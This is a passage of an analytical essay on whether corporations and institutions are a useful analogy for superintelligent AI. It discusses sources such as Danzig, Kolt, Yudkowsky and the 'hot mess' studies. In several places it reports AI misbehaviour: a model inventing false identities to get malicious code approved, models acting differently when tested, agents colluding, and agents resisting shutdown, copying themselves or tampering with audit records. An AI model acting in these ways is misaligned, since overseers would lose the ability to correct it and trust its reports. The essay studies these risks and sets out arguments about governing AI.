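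Scientific evidence didn't stop the companies. The US government published its own report on smoking and health in 1964, despite industry interference described in *Clearing the Air*, a book about the report. Lawsuits by American states in the 1990s did much more to restrain the companies. The settlements made millions of internal documents public, as the Center for Public Integrity's *How the spin doctors talked up tobacco as thousands died* recounts. In 1998 the largest companies agreed with 46 states to shut down the research committee's successor, 45 years after the meeting at the Plaza.

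About 22,000 Americans a year were dying of lung cancer when the campaign began, and 156,900 died of it in 2000. The campaign can't account for the whole increase, because the population grew and many of the later victims had probably started smoking before 1954. Nobody knows how many of them would have quit if the companies had been honest.

The tobacco case supports a limited version of the claim that corporations are out of control. Cigarette companies harmed their own customers for decades, and the public took 45 years to stop the deception. But the companies never ruled anyone, and courts and state governments eventually forced them to change. The delay may be the more worrying part for AI, because a society that can survive a 45-year delay in dealing with cigarettes might not survive even a short one in dealing with a system that improves every few months.

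### A distraction, or something that makes corporations worse?

People who accept the comparison disagree about what it implies for AI. Chiang concluded in 2017 that superintelligence is a distraction. He wanted people to worry about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon rather than about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He thought the fears of superintelligence were sincere but came from technologists imagining a machine as ruthless as their own companies. He didn't accuse anyone of a deliberate trick, and Zuckerberg, who would have gained most from pointing at "a monster on the horizon", was fairly complacent about AI.

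Readers have often attributed the same conclusion to Stross. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018), a list of recommendations from a technology publisher, summed up his talk as "don't worry about AI", which isn't really what he argued. He did dismiss the singularity, and he saw little evidence that self-directed, human-like AI would arrive soon. (That forecast now looks wrong, given that Mythos 5 invented false identities to get malicious code approved.) But much of the talk is about AI making existing problems worse, and he says that AI changes too fast for the law, which copes with it even less well than with corporations.

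His main example is the decision in the mid-1990s to pay for the public web with advertising. Advertisers want attention, and attention is scarce, so they need to learn as much as they can about each person. Software that chooses what people see on Facebook or Twitter therefore shows them whatever will hold their attention, including things that frighten them. Political campaigns then adopted the same tools. On this account, the software served the advertising business's existing goal far better than people could, and no machine had to develop a goal of its own.

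Tim O'Reilly, who founded the publisher O'Reilly Media, put this second conclusion most directly. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly 2023) argues that corporations create and own AI systems, and that the systems "will inherit their objectives". He thinks putting humans in charge doesn't help much, because companies pay their executives and directors in stock options, which gives them the same goal as the corporation they are supposed to restrain. Chiang later moved in this direction too. According to NAB Amplify's report on an essay he wrote for the *New Yorker*, he considers AI dangerous to the extent that it increases the power of capitalism.

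The second conclusion, that AI will make badly aimed corporations more powerful, is easier to defend than the first, that AI is a distraction. The second only requires assuming that AI will be useful to those corporations. The first requires showing that AI itself will not be very dangerous, which evidence about corporations cannot do.

Saying that an AI system would "inherit" its owner's objectives is still too confident, because training could go wrong in the way the standard argument for AI takeover describes and give the system other objectives. If a system did faithfully serve its company, the result would be a more powerful company, which is not an AI takeover as long as people still run it. But Stross notes that companies keep an employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. Runciman wonders what would happen if states, corporations and machines began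 to cooperate and left people out. The concern would then be gradual disempowerment, and it would matter less whether we call the thing in charge a company or an AI.

### Alexander's reply to Chiang

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in 2018 in a Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts that corporations and superintelligent AI would be alike in some ways, since both are optimisers, processes that push towards some measure and ignore everything else. Corporations aren't unusual in this, because evolution optimises for reproduction and politics for electability. The people at Facebook know that friendships away from a screen matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects that a superintelligence would similarly know what humans value but not care about it.

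But he rejects the use of this likeness to argue that fears about AI are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he says, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that humans will therefore never build one.

Alexander also distrusts Chiang's claim that technologists are projecting their own faults onto machines. In his experience, when a woman says her husband hates their children, amateur therapists may decide that she hates them herself, then learn that the husband has been abusing them. Someone can always invent an explanation for why a person holds a belief, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true. Alexander points out that many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, and their failings are not evidence about the climate. Chiang's explanation also gets the history wrong, because Bostrom, at Oxford, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky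 worked out the argument about superintelligence before Silicon Valley took an interest.

Several readers replied that he had missed the point. One, komponisto, thought Chiang was writing about capitalism and restated his argument as "Capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons tech billionaires think AI is dangerous," which isn't an argument against AI being dangerous. Another, yodelyak, added that the organisations most likely to build a dangerous AI are companies that care mainly about money, so a less ruthless economy would also make AI safer.

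This defence fits most of Chiang's essay, which ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, but not all of it. Chiang also made a claim about AI when he wrote that the sincerity of the fears "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He gave two direct reasons. First, the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, weren't useful for physical tasks such as cooking eggs, which is an argument about the AI of 2017. Second, he thought superintelligence was so poorly defined that we could just as well imagine a benevolent genie or a machine that only proves theorems. One of Alexander's readers replied that if a superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, it would be strange to assume that most of them are safe.

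Alexander's reply shows that Chiang's conclusion doesn't follow but, as his readers noticed, gives hardly any reason to think that AI is dangerous. He said he would answer a direct argument if Chiang made one, and linked to his earlier writing on superintelligence.

Chiang's best point, about corporations, weakens his dismissal of AI risk. He doubts that a machine could be brilliant and still never question its goal. But the corporations he describes are full of intelligent people who can question the goal, and he says they carry on anyway. If he is right about them, understanding that a goal is bad isn't enough to make a powerful agent give it up, and there is less reason to expect an intelligent AI to abandon a harmful goal.

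Chiang makes a better argument in a later *New Yorker* article, which Olsen summarises in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang examines the idea of an intelligence explosion and finds it less plausible the more closely he looks at its assumptions. That argument is about computers, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what corporations are like.

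## The view that institutions show how machines can be governed

Governments, companies and markets have troubled people for centuries, and people have learned a good deal about controlling them. Some writers therefore draw practical advice from the comparison with AI. The most detailed advice comes from *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. Danzig treats all three as inventions that make up for the limited amount of data one human mind can handle.

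### Narrow inputs and patterns

In Danzig's account, each of these systems first reduces reality to a standard kind of input. A market takes in offers to buy and sell, a bureaucracy takes in entries on forms, and a machine takes in pixels or digits. The system then looks for patterns in these inputs, or checks whether a case fits a pattern, without knowing what causes the pattern. Similarly, someone who has noticed that rain tends to follow a falling barometer can forecast rain without knowing why the two are connected. For bureaucracies, Danzig is thinking of junior officials, who apply rules, and he accepts that their superiors can add some understanding.

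This method is fast and handles huge amounts of data, but its results are hard to trace because so many inputs go into each one. This is why newspapers give inconsistent explanations of the previous day's share prices. The systems are also brittle, because they don't account for anything missing from their inputs and can't detect when an input is wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, bonds backed by risky mortgages carried the top credit rating, and investors who relied on it were badly misled. People who can't see how a system reaches its results, or predict when it will fail, risk losing control of it.

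Danzig thinks how much people need to understand about a machine depends on their role. A driver can use an automatic gearbox without understanding how it works. An officer who uses a machine to help decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile needs to know how far to trust the machine. Regulators need to know the most, because their job is to distrust the system.

Part of this account is out of date. Danzig took the deep learning of the time as his example of machine intelligence and wrote that only humans had insight into causes. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt 2026) describes AI agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which does work that usually requires skilled software engineers. A program probably needs some grasp of cause and effect to find and repair faults in other software. But a machine that understands causes can be opaque to the people in charge of it, so Danzig's advice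 about supervision may still apply.

### Supervising a machine like a junior official

Engineers usually control a machine by designing it carefully, testing it against a specification and then approving it for use. This assumes that the machine will keep behaving much as it did in the tests. Danzig thinks the assumption fails for systems that keep changing and operate in situations nobody fully foresaw.

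He suggests treating such a machine more like a new official. A government agency trains and tests its recruits. After they pass, it puts them on probation, supervises them and audits their work, then gives them wider responsibilities or removes them. An agency might similarly let an AI system recommend decisions on disability claims, and later let it decide the simple ones alone. Inspectors would keep sampling its records, and the agency would take the power back if errors became more common.

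This proposal is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand what goes on inside the machine. Supervisors can't read an official's mind either, and they manage by watching what the official does over a long period.

The main difficulty, which Danzig himself points out, is the lack of time. Controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries, and armies had a similarly long time to learn how to manage soldiers. AI is spreading and acting much faster, so regulators would have to build equivalent systems in a fraction of the time, while AI will be changing the regulators' own bureaucracies. Danzig also complains that investment goes overwhelmingly into the technology, with far less spent on training its users and even less on training the people who will regulate it.

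He expects regulation to follow a disaster, as it usually has. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the 1929 stock market crash and passed new financial rules after the 2008 crisis. The statutes that restrained the East India Company and the factory laws of industrial Britain also came after much harm. Learning from disasters works if society can still act on the lessons afterwards, which it could not do after an AI takeover.

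Danzig discusses takeover only briefly. He argues that even a superintelligence would know nothing without data. If it had weapons, it would still need to know where to aim them, and to control people through rewards and punishments, as governments mostly do, it would need to know a lot about them. He therefore wants data to get as much attention as machines. Data is a sensible place to look for a means of control, but Danzig expects that control to weaken. Until now, machines have mostly relied on data collected by governments and businesses, and he thinks simulations and internet-connected devices will make machines less dependent on them.

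### Weyl and Farrell on systems made from human knowledge

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further than Danzig and says superintelligence already exists. The Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), the announcement of his Harvard talk, lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as "the real superintelligences". Like those who call markets superintelligent, he uses the word in a weak sense, for any system that gives people capabilities they lack on their own.

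His claim about design has more substance. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that he argued in the talk that engineers make digital systems dangerous and less useful when they separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that would keep them stable. His example was *kaizen*, a method that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave assembly-line workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the process, and the workers used it to improve their own step.

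Weyl also thinks that groups can act together only if they have common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker sees that the emperor is naked, but nobody can be sure that the others see it too until a child laughs. Weyl thinks that social media damages common knowledge and that better software could restore it. The Columbia Data Science Institute's report on a later lecture describes a Taiwanese platform that groups users by viewpoint and shows them posts that people in opposing groups agree on. Tools like this might help citizens notice that they share a worry about AI, but the citizens would still need a way to act on it, which is harder if the AI system is working against them.

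In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues deny that today's large models are agents. They compare a large model, which summarises an enormous body of human writing and images, to a market price, which summarises what many buyers and sellers know and want. Both summaries are "lossy", meaning that they discard details that can't be recovered from the summary alone. Before 2008, for instance, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building up. Large models similarly tend to be least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data.

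The article also describes how societies restrained earlier inventions of this kind, using editors, peer review and libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and colleagues stress that these restraints appeared only because people inside and outside the industries worked hard for them, and that the restraints needed constant revision. On this reading, history gives some reason to think that people can govern AI, but not that this will happen without similar effort.

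Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines power through the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into a poorer batch to sell it at a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked merely technical.

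Farrell and Shalizi's Chinese example creates a problem for Danzig's audits. Senior officials in China judged provincial administrators by figures such as economic growth, and the administrators learned to manipulate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if senior officials turn to AI-written reports instead, their subordinates will try to influence the documents the AI reads. An auditor also has to rely on some record of performance, and the audited party has a reason to tamper with it. An AI system under audit could have the same reason if it has goals of its own.

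Farrell and colleagues say that large language models aren't agents, though they allow that future systems might be. If they are right, there is little reason to fear that large models will take over. But companies now build agents out of these models by giving them a task and letting them use a computer, as with Claude Code. Even if a model is a summary of human culture, it can be part of a system that pursues a goal.

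### Societies of AI agents

James Evans, one of the four authors, has since co-written *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), also in *Science*. The three reject the idea of a single giant mind that improves itself until it dominates everything. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

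Some of their evidence comes from a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They found that the text a model produces while working on a problem often reads like an argument between several people. They tested the effect of this internal debate by amplifying it, and report that it contributes to the models' accuracy on hard problems.

Evans and colleagues also propose controlling AI agents through institutions with clearly defined roles. A courtroom can function whoever the judge is, because everyone knows what a judge is supposed to do. Developers now commonly train a model by having people rate its answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of what the raters like. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. In the institutions they propose, some AI systems would check others. A labour ministry's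 AI, for example, might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. Without such systems, they say, financial regulators would have to use spreadsheets to oversee trading firms equipped with AI.

This would solve Danzig's problem of speed, since the supervisors would be as fast as the systems they supervise. But a courtroom doesn't function if the judge takes bribes, and someone likewise has to make sure that the AI auditors do their job. The auditors also may not be independent of the systems they audit. Kolt notes that developers will probably build most agents on a handful of underlying models, so the same flaw could turn up in many of them at once. If an auditor and the system it audits share a blind spot, the audit will miss it. Agents might also cooperate when they are supposed to compete. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites experiments in which agents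 with competing incentives colluded and divided up markets.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026), by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, examined 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that they developed the same institutions as human societies within three to five days. But the study measured this by counting mentions, including about 100,000 related to political systems. Models trained on human writing would probably talk about government whether or not they governed anything, and the study leaves open whether the agents were coordinating or repeating patterns from their training. The four highest-scoring posts also give some reason to doubt that agents would govern themselves well, since all four involved social engineering, or attempts to manipulate the reader.

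The scientist Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work, replied in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He points out that groups can also make people stupider. He suggests that collective intelligence may have brought humanity this far and that collective stupidity may now be cancelling it out. In that case, agents that learn from human knowledge might not get much further than humans have. Holme doesn't claim to know whether this is true, and he wants researchers to find out before anyone goes ahead.

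He also doubts that the analogy with human society will last. Agents resemble people for now because developers modelled them on people, but commercial pressure could soon make them less alike. Such a change would be a bigger problem for the plan to govern agents through institutions than for the claim that groups of them will be clever. Courts and ministries suit human motives and weaknesses. If those of agents turn out to be different, designers will have to study how agents behave to learn which institutions work for them. Danzig's continuous supervision would at least produce some of that evidence.

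### The law's record with corporations and governments

Kolt, a legal scholar, accepts that the problem isn't entirely new, because the law has dealt for centuries with harm from corporations and governments, which have superhuman capabilities. This has raised the questions of how careful a "reasonable corporation" should be and whether a government can have a "guilty mind". He calls the law's record, "to put it diplomatically, mixed". He might have in mind results such as the courts' failure to hold anyone adequately responsible for the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster.

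Like Kuipers and Stross, Kolt points out that some corporations have become powerful enough to shape the law for their own purposes. AI could have even more influence, because it is starting to write the law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used ChatGPT to draft legislation, and some American judges use AI to research and draft opinions. Kolt imagines an agent writing lenient rules on cryptocurrency so that it can trade more freely. He also worries that the law could become so complex that people can no longer understand it or take part in making it.

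### Whether sanctions can reach a machine

The law restrains corporations largely by threatening them. A corporation can't go to prison or feel ashamed, and although a fine takes some of its money, the corporation changes course only if people in it decide to. Directors fear losing their jobs, managers fear prosecution and disgrace, and shareholders fear losing money. The threat is much weaker if those people expect to escape the consequences. For example, the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza in 1953 had little reason to fear a settlement that came 45 years later.

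Suppose someone cares only about consequences, like the "bad man" that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes used to explain the law. He will break a rule if his gain, *G*, is greater than the penalty, *S*, multiplied by the chance of paying it, *p*. If he has a one in ten chance of paying a $10 million fine, he will obey unless he stands to gain more than $1 million.

With an AI agent, both *p* and *S* could be very small. A very capable agent might break the law in ways that humans can't detect, or find harmful schemes that break no law, leaving nothing to punish. The penalties Kolt lists are disabling the agent, confiscating its assets, banning it from certain activities, and altering or destroying it. Evans and colleagues note that agents can now split into several copies, and an agent may lose very little if the authorities delete one. Developers may not want to build in penalties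 that would cost them money, and humans may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are. Even if humans could disable it, Kolt thinks it unclear whether the threat would deter it, because its motives may be so unlike a person's.

One possible substitute for fear is the instrumental goal of staying in operation, which should make the threat of a shutdown matter to an agent. The same goal also gives the agent a reason to hide what it does, copy itself elsewhere or resist. A frightened manager may want to do something similar, but he has fewer means and usually needs help from colleagues. Such threats would therefore work best on AI systems that people could easily overpower anyway.

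The law could instead punish the people who build and use AI, since they do fear fines and prison. This fits Danzig's view that the most urgent task is to regulate how companies and governments use machines. The threat of punishment could make a company test a system for longer or decide not to release it. Kolt says it is hard to hold someone liable for what an autonomous agent did without instructions. A more basic limit is that an owner who doesn't know how to control a machine can't make it obey, however much they fear punishment.

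Kolt sees more promise in an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart thought that people in a healthy legal system don't obey only to avoid punishment. They take an "internal point of view", using the law as a standard for judging their own and other people's conduct. An AI agent that did this would obey even when nobody was watching, and might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Kolt thinks this would be hard to achieve. It is hard to tell an agent committed to the law from one that merely behaves well under observation, and current models often detect when they are being tested and behave differently. If developers could reliably instil such a commitment, they would already have solved much of the alignment problem, and they would have done so by training the machine rather than by copying how the law controls companies.

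Danzig's proposal depends less on fear than the criminal law does. Promotion and dismissal motivate officials who care about their careers, and there is no reason to assume that a machine would care. But promotion and dismissal also move power away from officials who have used it badly. An agency that restricts an AI system after a run of errors will likewise limit the damage, whether or not the system minds. This works only if the agency can spot the errors and still do without the system, which will be difficult if it has already laid off the staff who used to do the work.

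## The view that a superintelligence would differ in kind from any institution

Experience in governing institutions helps with AI only if a superintelligence would be enough like an institution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, thinks one would be quite different. He makes the case in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment.

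Yudkowsky grants that corporations, because they consist of people, can reason about almost anything and understand other people well enough to deceive them. He also agrees that they far outperform any individual on work that can be divided. He compares them with a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. The main differences he finds are in strategy, self-improvement, copying and motive.

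### Strategy

Yudkowsky's test for strategy is instrumental efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't think of a plan that would, in expectation, serve the agent's aims better than the one the agent is already using.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* illustrates this with chess. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks silly to an ordinary player, the player should assume the move is better than it looks. Similarly, if someone predicts that a superintelligence will follow a certain plan, and we can think of a better one in five minutes, we should doubt the prediction.

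Companies clearly fail this test. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that many investors had recognised for years. An investor who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price towards the right level. But most investors who notice that a company is badly run have no profitable way to fix it. Takeover bids are a partial exception, since a buyer can replace the management. Yudkowsky argues that if companies were efficient, a customer could get the best nuclear plant anyone can imagine just by paying for it under a well-designed contract.

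Yudkowsky gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. Even with thousands of clever employees, it would probably not have played far above the level of its strongest player, and the world champion would have beaten it.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, uses a simple model to explain the difficulty. Each employee suggests a strategy of random quality, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the company uses the best suggestion. On these assumptions, the best of 10 ideas averages about 131, the best of 100 about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165. Miles quotes lower figures from a simulation, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, but returns diminish in both cases.

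The model also overstates what companies can do, because people with similar backgrounds tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to recognise the best one. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to a human expert and more or less won the game. Miles thinks a Go-playing company would never have made that move. Even if an employee had suggested it, the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it. So a company's strategy can't be much better than its decision-makers' judgement, however many people it employs.

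### Self-improvement

A company can hire better people and train them, but it can't redesign their brains, which supply almost all of its intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that crude attempts to improve a company's thinking tend to bog it down in bureaucracy and internal rules.

Companies also neglect improvements they could make. For example, very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready by June, and the odds serve as a forecast. This may be because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

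An AI system might be able to rewrite its own algorithms, so each improvement could help it find the next. An employee who finds a better way to plan still has to persuade colleagues to adopt it.

Yudkowsky leaves open whether the returns to this kind of improvement would diminish, and the limits of human brains don't show whether they would. If the returns stayed high and the AI thought very fast, a rival project two months behind might never catch up.

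### Copying

A growing company has to hire people who know little about the business at first, have their own careers and families to think about, and can share what they know only by talking and writing. An AI with more computing power could run more copies of itself, each with everything the original had learned. Yudkowsky thinks the copies could cooperate perfectly. The AI could also use the extra hardware to run one bigger mind, which would help with problems that can't be divided into parts. A company can't combine its employees into a single, more capable mind.

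Whether the copies would cooperate perfectly depends on what they want. Copies of a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to compete, since none of them cares which copy makes the paperclips. If an AI wanted above all to keep itself running, its copies might compete for scarce computers. They would still share skills and habits of thought, and would probably be much easier to coordinate than a thousand new employees. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore has some force even if the copies don't cooperate perfectly.

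### Motive

Yudkowsky says that tobacco companies have sometimes acted "psychopathically" towards the outside world, but even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. He can imagine a board of directors somehow ending up making a decision that killed everyone, including the directors. But companies don't normally pursue their own interests against the non-financial interests of every executive, director, employee and shareholder at once.

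The interests of individuals also limit what companies do in less extreme cases. A company might gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive, but the managers who arranged the murder would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to other people. Companies sometimes fight hard to survive, but sometimes their executives are too lazy to respond to competition. No director or employee will go to literally any lengths to save the firm. A paperclip maximiser would have no members whose other interests could limit it in this way.

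This difference is real, but it mainly protects the people inside a company. A company can do enormous harm to outsiders without threatening the lives of its own staff. The paperclip maximiser kills people by definition, because Yudkowsky has given it a goal that is incompatible with human survival. Someone who doubts that real AI systems will have such goals can accept the whole comparison and still not be worried.

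### The errors Yudkowsky sees in the analogy

Yudkowsky thinks that arguing from corporations to superintelligences is a mistake if these differences matter to the question under discussion, and that the mistake has several familiar forms. One is the "noncentral fallacy", in which someone puts an unusual case into a category and then treats it like the typical members. For example, someone might call corporations superintelligences and conclude that superintelligences are manageable. A related mistake is "reference class tennis", in which each side picks its own set of past cases and insists that AI belongs with them.

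Yudkowsky calls the reassuring version of the analogy "precedented therefore harmless". This is the argument that because people have already dealt with something similar, the new thing is no more dangerous. He treats it as a variety of the "harmless supernova fallacy", his name for reasoning that would make even an exploding star seem safe. An example would be arguing that a supernova is harmless because people have long lived with fire, which is also hot.

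He calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. The charge partly applies to Chiang, who gave direct reasons for doubting superintelligence but spent most of his 2017 essay on companies. It doesn't apply to people who worry about both corporations and superintelligence.

Grace isn't guilty of "precedented therefore harmless" either. She asked what makes AI more dangerous than a corporation, and Yudkowsky's differences are possible answers.

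### Whether danger requires efficiency

One commenter on Arbital's efficiency page accepted that corporations aren't superintelligent in Yudkowsky's sense but thought this mattered little to the analogy. Efficiency roughly means being smarter than people in every way, whereas discussions of AI risk usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter saw no reason why the safety problem should change qualitatively when the last human advantage disappears.

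The same commenter found it more helpful to picture AI as an idealised corporation than as an idealised human. They thought that organisations have their own alignment problem, and that a good solution to either problem would be worth studying for the other, though they considered the AI problem much more important.

A reply in that discussion argued that enough raw cognitive power could plausibly produce efficiency, and that efficiency distinguishes superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. But it conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less. A government can be dangerous while making plenty of mistakes that its citizens can see. Failing the efficiency test therefore shows that corporations are weaker than the AI Yudkowsky has in mind, but not that they are a poor guide to the AI systems that might come before it.

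Yudkowsky's argument about efficiency also appears almost word for word in a comment on AI Impacts' survey page. A commenter replying to it agrees that existing corporations are probably nowhere near as dangerous as a superintelligence could be. The commenter adds that an agent may be efficient relative to one group of people but not another, so history might contain cases in which people tried in advance to constrain an institution that would later outplan them. The drafters of a constitution do something like this when they try to bind a government that will outlive them and employ far more expertise than they have.

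Such cases would be useful even though none of them involves an agent that outplans all of humanity. AI Impacts asks whether people can control a group only by limiting its intelligence, or whether some methods work equally well as the group becomes more intelligent. If historians found a method that kept working, it would be natural to try it on AI. If every known method got weaker as the gap in intelligence widened, that would support Yudkowsky's pessimism better than the paperclip maximiser does, because the evidence would come from real agents.

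### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Self-improvement and copying could give almost any capable AI system an advantage. But flawless strategy and total indifference to people are features of an ideal maximiser, and real AI systems may be nothing like one. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that people who fear a misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning much more consistent in its aims than any human or institution. He proposed instead that more intelligent entities usually behave less consistently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

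He tested the idea on 14 acquaintances, who all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which gave 60 entities to rank. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and each person who ranked the entities received them in a random order.

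Raters judged the more intelligent living creatures to be less coherent, and the same was true of organisations and AI models. They considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. Comparisons between the categories are shaky, though. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual human simply because organisations consist of humans.

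Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and its results suggestive. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood that question differently. He also noted that behaviour we don't understand can look incoherent. A crow might pursue its aims as consistently as a sea anemone does but seem less coherent because its plans are harder to follow.

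A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the survey, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suspected a selection effect in the list of organisations. If organisations become well known by being either clever or well coordinated, the list will leave out those that are neither, and the two qualities will seem to conflict even if they are unrelated in general. The commenter also thought that the raters had confused coherence with simplicity when they judged animals and plants. An oak tree is easy to describe, but if it is given a lever that dispenses water, it won't pull the lever when it needs water.

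The most damaging reply in that discussion accepts the survey's result but denies that it is reassuring. People kill vast numbers of amoebas with soap and bleach, though amoebas are presumably more coherent than we are. The raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, yet Congress passes laws that bind them. The Congress example also weakens the suggestion that incoherence makes corporations safe, since institutions can do great damage without consistent aims. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly recommends asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings.

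Sohl-Dickstein had seen part of this problem. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. Developers also have reasons to select for effective capability, since customers won't pay much for a very capable system that keeps undermining its own work.

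### Measuring how AI models err

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, went on to measure the behaviour of AI models directly. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the five researchers. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has bias but no variance. The measure called "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

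For a single software test that the model's code either passes or fails, their formula gives these results:

| Share of attempts that pass | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

In this simple case, a model that nearly always succeeds has high error-incoherence. The measure describes what kind of errors remain, not how many.

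The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 500 software repairs and questions about AI safety. On one question about being disconnected, picked because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

The clearest result is that variance made up more of models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, but difficulty can't fully explain the result, because among attempts at the same science question, the longer ones were substantially more incoherent and about equally accurate. The same pattern appeared among attempts at the same software repair.

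The results for model size are mixed. When Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered general-knowledge questions, the larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models made smaller errors, but their consistent errors (bias) shrank faster than their inconsistent ones (variance). The models seem to have learned the right goal before they learned to reach it reliably. This differs from the paperclip story, in which a system becomes very good at reaching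 the wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post, objects that their measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. By that measure, it says, a model with tiny errors could be almost entirely "incoherent" and still be very good at getting what it wants, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence was unchanged or higher in larger models. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

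The researchers conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. They have since changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the paper.

David Johnston, who defended the paper in the same discussion, thinks the results are still informative. We would expect a very capable AI with the wrong goal to fail consistently, because it would know what served that goal and do it. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that an AI does not fit this description. The post's author answered that a deceptive AI could behave well while people were measuring it, so the test might miss the systems that matter most.

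Johnston's point seems right for models that aren't hiding anything, but the inconsistency may be fairly easy to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each accounted for half of a model's error, averaging 32 answers would cut variance to about 3 per cent of the remaining error, and the rest would be consistent. An AI that can run many copies of itself could do this whenever it has time to compare answers before acting, but not after it has taken a step that it can't undo.

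The experiments also leave out the case that worries Yudkowsky most, in which developers train a model towards the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that the goals in their tasks contained no meaningful mistake of this kind. They fear that such a mistake, where it did occur, would come to dominate as the model became more capable and its other errors shrank.

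## How much more capable is an organisation than a person?

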